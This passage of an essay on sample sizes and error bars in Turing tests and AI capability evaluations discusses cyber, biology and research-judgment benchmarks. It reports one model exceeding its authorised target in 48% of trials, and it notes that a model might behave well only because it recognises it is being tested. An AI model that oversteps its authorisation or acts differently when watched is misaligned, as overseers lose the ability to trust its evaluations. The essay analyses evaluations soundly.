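A test for a steady trend can also miss a rise followed by a fall. Averaged over the two models, readers' accuracy was about 55% with one comment, 71% with eight and 60% with sixteen. The difference between one comment and eight is significant (p = 0.0018), even after a Bonferroni correction for comparing five lengths with the shortest. Given 71% accuracy with eight comments, the square-root model predicts 78% with sixteen, compared with the 60% observed. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that readers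 lost focus in the longest discussions. Their study is stronger evidence that length helps up to a point than that it has no effect.

*Human or Machine?* provides weaker evidence. Its listeners heard recorded dialogues, nearly all 20 to 60 seconds long, and judged whether the second speaker was human. The researchers grouped the verdicts by dialogue length and tested for a trend, with p-values of 0.10 for human speakers, 0.31 for AI systems and 0.11 for synthetic speech read from a script. They concluded that length alone does not significantly affect the chance of passing.

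Under the square-root model, listeners' accuracy should rise by 6 to 8 points as recordings lengthen from 30 to 55 seconds. With the numbers of verdicts published, the trend tests for human speakers and AI systems would each have only a 25% to 50% chance of detecting such a rise, even if all the verdicts were independent. Accuracy rose by about 7 points for human speakers but fell by about 4 for AI systems. We therefore can't determine from this study whether length has an effect, and we can infer little from half a minute more of listening about what a judge could learn by asking questions for an hour.

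### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

One well-known set of rules instead uses very long conversations and very few judges. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules they published, three judges each interview four candidates, the computer and three humans, for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. Each judge then says whether each candidate is human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human.

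The computer passes only if at least two of the three judges call it human and its median rank equals or exceeds that of at least two of the three humans.

Two hours allow far more probing than any of the live tests above, so a machine that relies on charm or stock questions should struggle to pass. But three verdicts are too few to estimate the fooling rate with any precision. If the computer fools two of the three judges, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true fooling rate runs from 9% to 99%.

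The ranking rule is also harsh. If the judges can't tell the computer from the humans, every order of the four candidates is equally likely, and the computer meets the ranking requirement 56% of the time. It therefore fails the bet at least 44% of the time, as would a fourth human in its place. More judges or longer interviews wouldn't solve this, because the rule requires the computer to rank at least as high as most of the humans, with no margin for falling slightly behind.

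Using so few judges mainly helps weak machines. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of recognising the computer and ranking it last, and otherwise calls it human and gives it one of the other three ranks at random. The computer would fool at least two of the three judges 22% of the time, and pass both tests about 12% of the time. With 31 judges, its chance of fooling a majority would be about 1%. The bet covers any computer up to the deadline. If five such machines each made one independent attempt, the chance of at least one passing would be nearly 50%.

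The same 24 hours could instead give 39 judges about 37 minutes each with the computer and a human side by side. If judges couldn't tell the two apart, 39 forced choices would have about an 80% chance of showing that the computer's win rate was above 30%. Each judge would have much less time to find a weakness, but one or two gullible judges could no longer decide the bet.

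## Sample size and thresholds in AI capability evaluations

Under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, a few verdicts are reduced to a yes or no. The results of many AI evaluations are likewise reduced to whether a model has a capability, such as breaking into a computer network. As with Eugene's 10 out of 30, the observed rate may not show whether the true rate is above or below the threshold.

### "The model can" and "the model cannot"

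Suppose a developer promises to restrict any model that completes a dangerous task in more than 20% of attempts. An evaluator needs a lower confidence bound above 20% to show that a model exceeds this threshold, and an upper bound below 20% to show that it doesn't. The table gives the results that would establish each claim with a 5% chance of error, if the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Successes that show "cannot" | Undecided | Successes that show "can" |
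|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none possible | 0 to 4 | 5 or more |
| 30 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 10 | 11 or more |
| 100 | 0 to 13 | 14 to 27 | 28 or more |

The developer has to state in its promise what happens in the undecided range. If it restricts only models that have been shown to exceed 20%, small tests favour release. A model with a true rate of 40% would go unrestricted 63% of the time with 10 attempts, 29% with 30, and less than 1% with 100. The same loophole lets a machine pass a Turing test when too few judges take part to show a difference.

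If the developer instead restricts every model that hasn't been shown to be below 20%, a small test makes release less likely. Even a model that failed all 10 attempts would stay restricted. A model with a true rate of 5% would be cleared 81% of the time with 30 attempts and almost always with 100, so the developer has a reason to run a bigger test.

A claim that a model can do something at all needs no threshold, because one genuine success proves it. But no number of failures can rule out a tiny success rate, so anyone who claims that a model "cannot" do something has to specify a rate.

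### Zero failures in *n* trials

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI tested without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

What a result of 0% rules out depends on the number of trials. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

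(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true failure rate is about 3/n. That bound is 10% for 30 trials (9.5% by the exact formula), 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

A model whose failure rate equals the bound would fail at least once in 95% of batches of n trials. So after 100 trials without a failure, an evaluator still can't rule out that the model would probably fail at least once in the next 100. If people use a system millions of times a day, even a bound of 0.1% allows thousands of failures a day.

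The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the claim is about. In a change log entry of 9 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It advises reading the results alongside evidence that the model can recognise evaluations. If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, it could pass any number of trials and still fail in use.

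The same reasoning gives a lower bound when every trial succeeds. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested whether the models could find and exploit a way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra completed all twelve tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one. GPT-6 Astra completed eleven before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth.

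For twelve successes in twelve tests, the lower bound on the success rate p solves p¹² = 0.05, which gives 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, it is 76% if the interrupted test doesn't count and 66% if it counts as a failure. Either way, this is strong evidence that both models can break into this network more often than not. Twelve tests are enough here because the success rate is so high. Showing that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time would take 299 failures in a row.

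### Items, runs, participants and graders

All twelve tests took place in one simulated network, so they show how much GPT-6.2 Astra's results vary between runs but not between networks. The 78% bound therefore applies only to this network, and a claim about well-defended companies in general would require tests in many networks.

Repeated runs on one item are like repeated verdicts by one judge, so extra runs can't make up for a shortage of items. With 92 items, a true score of 60%, and a correlation of 0.5 between runs on the same item, one run per item gives a standard error of 5.1 percentage points. Ten runs per item reduce it to 3.8 points, but no number of runs can bring it below 3.6.

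Items can also resemble each other, which reduces the effective sample size. Suppose a benchmark has 500 programming problems, 50 from each of ten software projects. If results on problems from the same project have a correlation of 0.05, the 500 problems are worth about 145 independent ones. Adding problems from the same ten projects could never raise that number above 200. The remedy is to draw problems from more projects, as the title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) suggests.

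Knopov and Shvai draw a similar distinction for training methods. A larger test set reduces the noise from test items, but only more training runs can average out the differences between separately trained copies of a model. A researcher who claims that a training method works therefore needs several training runs, while an evaluator can test whether one released model is dangerous without retraining it. Knopov and Shvai add that the choice of benchmark is a separate source of variation. Resampling one benchmark's items can't measure this variation, so a claim that goes beyond that benchmark requires testing on several.

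People add variation too. Participants in a trial of whether AI helps novices differ in skill, and experts grading a test disagree with each other. Grading errors are a particular problem because they can shift the average, and adding more items won't correct that.

The setup around a model can matter more than any of these. R&D World reports that OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, and 99.9% when an adapter preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. Readers could not have predicted the second score from a confidence interval around the first. The better result is the relevant one for a claim that a model can do something. An evaluator who claims that it cannot has to argue that nobody could get much more out of the model with better tools or prompts.

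### Nine completions among 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers off. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

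The main outcome was whether participants completed all three tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%). The one-sided p-value for a benefit was 0.759.

The difference between the two completion rates was far from significant. Their ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models might have cut completions by about three quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. With two more completions, the model group would have been ahead.

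Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the nine completions. For two rates a/m and b/n, the variance of the logarithm of their ratio is about

1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n

The variance of the log risk ratio here is 1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76 = 0.42. The 4 and 5 successes contribute 0.45, and the terms for the 153 participants subtract only 0.03. When an outcome is rare, a trial's precision therefore depends much more on the number of successes than on the number of participants.

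Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. Their sample size gave 90% power, assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. The table compares the result with those assumed rates and with the rates that experts and experienced forecasters predicted. The interval for the difference, in percentage points, is calculated from the published counts.

| | Without models | With models | Ratio | Difference |
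|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 | +22 points |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 | +15 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1 point |
| 95% interval for the result | | | 0.24 to 2.62 | −10 to +7 points |

Whether the trial rules out the expected benefit depends on whether the benefit is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The data are consistent with models doubling the completion rate, as both the planners and the forecasters expected. They are not consistent with a rise of 15 or 22 percentage points, because doubling a rate of 6.6% adds only about 7. The difference in points is more useful for estimating how many novices would succeed, and the ratio is more useful for estimating how much of the danger comes from AI.

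The trial also supports one "cannot" claim quite well. The 95% Wilson interval for the model group's completion rate runs from 2% to 13%, so it's very unlikely that 20% of such novices, using those models, would have finished the three tasks in eight weeks. But the group's 77 people are far too few to measure how much the models helped.

In their abstract, Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. To rule out a large benefit, the upper bound on the effect must fall below a chosen margin, but their superiority trial set no such margin. They acknowledge that the trial was underpowered. It had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. With a base rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling of the rate with 80% power would take about 250 people in each group.

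The individual tasks give some evidence of a benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). The 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 29 percentage points. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the p-value was 0.025, but this would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tasks. Excluding people after random assignment can also make the groups less comparable.

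Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the model group did better at 21 of them. The steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so this is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses. Using a statistical model fitted to the order of the steps, the estimated probability of a benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

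### Ninety-two pairs of research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored model-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model is right if it picks the proposal that researcher preferred.

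The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. Researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeler agreed with the labels 77% of the time. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which treat the pairs as independent.

| | Pairs | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 85 | 77% | 67% to 85% |
| Fable 5, all pairs | 92 | 60% | 50% to 69% |
| Fable 5, without the four most frequent proposals | 52 | 62% | 48% to 74% |
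| Fable 5, proposals answering different questions | 74 | 69% | 58% to 78% |

Baig and colleagues describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance. Its score of 60% is about 55 correct pairs, and a model that guessed would do at least that well 3.8% of the time. But Fable 5 was the best of 19 models. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance that at least one got 55 or more pairs right would have been about 52%, and the best score would have averaged about 60%.

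The other scores also look like guessing. The lowest is 41%, and the standard deviation of all 19 is 5.1 points, close to the 5.2 that pure guessing on 92 pairs would produce. The benchmark therefore gives no good reason to rank the 19 models.

The pairs are not independent either. They come from only 50 proposals, four of which appear ten times each, and one researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. If the 92 pairs carry as much information as 50 independent ones, Fable 5's interval widens to 46–72%.

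Dependence between pairs also affects the comparison with humans. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the gap between the researchers and Fable 5 would run from 4 to 31 points. If they carried only as much information as 50 independent pairs, the interval would just include zero. When Baig and colleagues removed the four most frequent proposals, the researchers' agreement dropped to 70% and Fable 5 scored 62%, which reduced the gap to 8 points. The 77% also depends on which pairs they left out when they limited how often a proposal could appear. Choosing those pairs at random gave results from 70% to 82%.

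The best evidence that Fable 5 has some judgment is that it got about 51 of 74 pairs right when the two proposals answered different questions, which guessing would rarely match. When both proposals answered the same question, it got only about 4 of 18 pairs right. On those pairs, models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions said not to. This tendency plausibly explains the low score, but the explanation rests on 18 pairs and on a split that Baig and colleagues examined along with many others.

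They also report that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. That is a gain of 11 pairs. If the two settings gave different answers on 31 pairs, 21 in favour of longer reasoning and 10 against, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.07.

Noise in the labels lowers scores. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, and the labels and the researchers checking them are equally accurate and err independently. If they agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 87% on *TASTE*. On the same assumptions, a model that scores 60% picks the better proposal about 63% of the time.

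The human figure also comes from people who had discussed the proposals. In the comments under the LessWrong version of *TASTE*, a co-author agreed that researchers' agreement beats chance only after discussion and only when they feel strongly confident. The co-author also granted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

A model can also score too low to be explained by guessing, though none of the 19 did. With 92 pairs, a guessing model will usually score between 40% and 60%, so a score is significantly below chance only if the model gets 36 or fewer pairs right (about 39%). A score that low would suggest that the model can tell the proposals apart but prefers the ones the researchers rejected.

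Evaluations can include more items by using existing labels. *SoundnessBench* (2026) labels 1,099 research proposals using peer reviews of the resulting papers. If the items are independent, a score of 60% would have a margin of error of about 3 points, compared with about 10 points for 100 items. But the reviewers had seen the finished papers, so the labels may not measure the quality of the proposals alone, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this. *SoundnessBench* therefore also includes expert judgments of a subset, based only on the proposals.

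Against those expert labels, Meta's Llama 3.3 recognised every strong proposal but only 5% of the weak ones. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 74% of the strong proposals and 56% of the weak ones. Under the original prompt, the model had approved nearly everything, like a judge who calls every witness human. Testing it only on strong proposals would not have revealed this, however large the sample.

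### Advice on error bars

Miller (2024) applied much of this reasoning to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Knopov and Shvai credit the paper with introducing paired comparisons, power calculations and standard errors that account for related questions. A paired comparison looks at the difference between two models on each question, so the difficulty of questions that are hard for both cancels out. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the number of questions needed.

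Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that conventional error bars are usually much too short on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve, so they are fine for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

The textbook standard error, √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], is zero after twelve successes in the twelve cyber tests, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%. Perfect scores are common when a model is good and the benchmark is small. A model with a true rate of 95% will answer all 30 questions on a benchmark correctly 21% of the time, and its "95%" interval then excludes the true rate. Wilson, exact and simple Bayesian intervals avoid this. If every true rate was equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian upper bound on the failure rate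 after n trials without a failure is about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the rule of three.

The checklist printed with *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to give error bars or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims. It also asks them to state which source of variation the bars cover, how they calculated them and what they assumed. It warns against symmetric bars that include impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

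Knopov and Shvai cite a 2020 study by Card and colleagues, which found that many common experiments on language processing were too small to detect the differences researchers were looking for.

### When the trial has to stay small

Large samples are hard to collect for some evaluations. Each of Hong and colleagues' participants had up to 156 hours in a laboratory. *TASTE* took about 90 hours of researchers' time to produce 92 usable pairs, and showing that a model matches the researchers within 10 points, with 80% power, would take about 300 pairs. Someone deciding whether to release a model next month can't wait for a result that is significant at the 5% level. By the time the results of a bigger trial are published, developers will have replaced the models it tested, as they have replaced all those in Hong and colleagues' trial.

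A small study is sometimes enough to show a difference in performance. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI models with 24 experts on eight tasks that test judgment in experimental research. The best model reached 2.3 times the experts' baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The whole interval is above 1, which supports the claim that the model beat the experts on tasks like these, but it is too wide to estimate the size of the lead precisely.

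When the result is less clear, a Bayesian analysis can still estimate how likely a benefit is. Hong and colleagues fitted a model to all five tasks in their trial, including pipetting and a measurement task. The model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so the estimate for each task also uses data from the others. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit.

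That probability depends heavily on borrowing information across tasks, which assumes that the tasks are related. If we look only at the main outcome and assume beforehand that every completion rate was equally likely, the probability that AI helped is a little over one in three. Pooling the tasks is sensible because 4 completions against 5 contain so little information, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

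A sequential test saves trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's success rate is nearer 5%, which is acceptable, or 20%, which is not. After each attempt, the *sequential probability ratio test* updates the ratio of the results' likelihood under a 20% success rate to their likelihood under a 5% rate. A success multiplies this ratio by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a failure multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84. To keep both kinds of error to about 5%, the evaluator stops and declares the model dangerous when the ratio reaches 19, or acceptable when it falls to 1/19.

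In a sequential test, the evaluator can stop and judge the model dangerous after three successes in a row, or safe after eighteen failures in a row. The test takes about 20 attempts on average if the true success rate is 20%, and about 30 if it is 5%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes 50. Sequential testing suits cyber evaluations because the evaluator sees the result of one attempt before starting the next. It would have helped Hong and colleagues much less, because all their participants worked during the same eight weeks.

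Knopov and Shvai suggest using early results more modestly, by estimating the variance from a small pilot and using a formula to calculate how many runs the main experiment needs. Pilots often underestimate the variance, which makes the main experiment too small. In Knopov and Shvai's experiments, using an upper confidence bound on the variance instead of the pilot's estimate greatly reduced this problem.

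The 5% level is only a convention, and it limits false alarms but not missed effects. Hong and colleagues' main test had a 5% chance of finding a benefit if none existed. Given the low completion rates, it also had a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds. That balance makes sense if false alarms are the main worry, but with a biological danger most people would rather risk a false alarm than miss a real effect.

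An evaluator can set the balance openly. Let P be the probability that the model is dangerous, M the cost of missing the danger and F the cost of a false alarm. Restricting the model is the better choice when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, or

P > F/(F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the evaluator should act when P is above 50%. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 5%.

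To apply this, the evaluator has to say how large a benefit counts as dangerous. The 85.5% in Hong and colleagues' analysis is the probability of any benefit, however small. If the uncertainty about the ratio follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their interval implies a probability of about 13% that AI at least doubled success on a typical task. Someone who regards a doubling as dangerous should restrict the models if they consider a miss more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

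People will disagree about that cost ratio, and a developer that profits from release has an interest in a low one. The ratio therefore needs to be public before the trial starts, like an equivalence margin. Otherwise, a developer that already knows the probability is 13% can decide that a miss is only six times as bad, and release the model.
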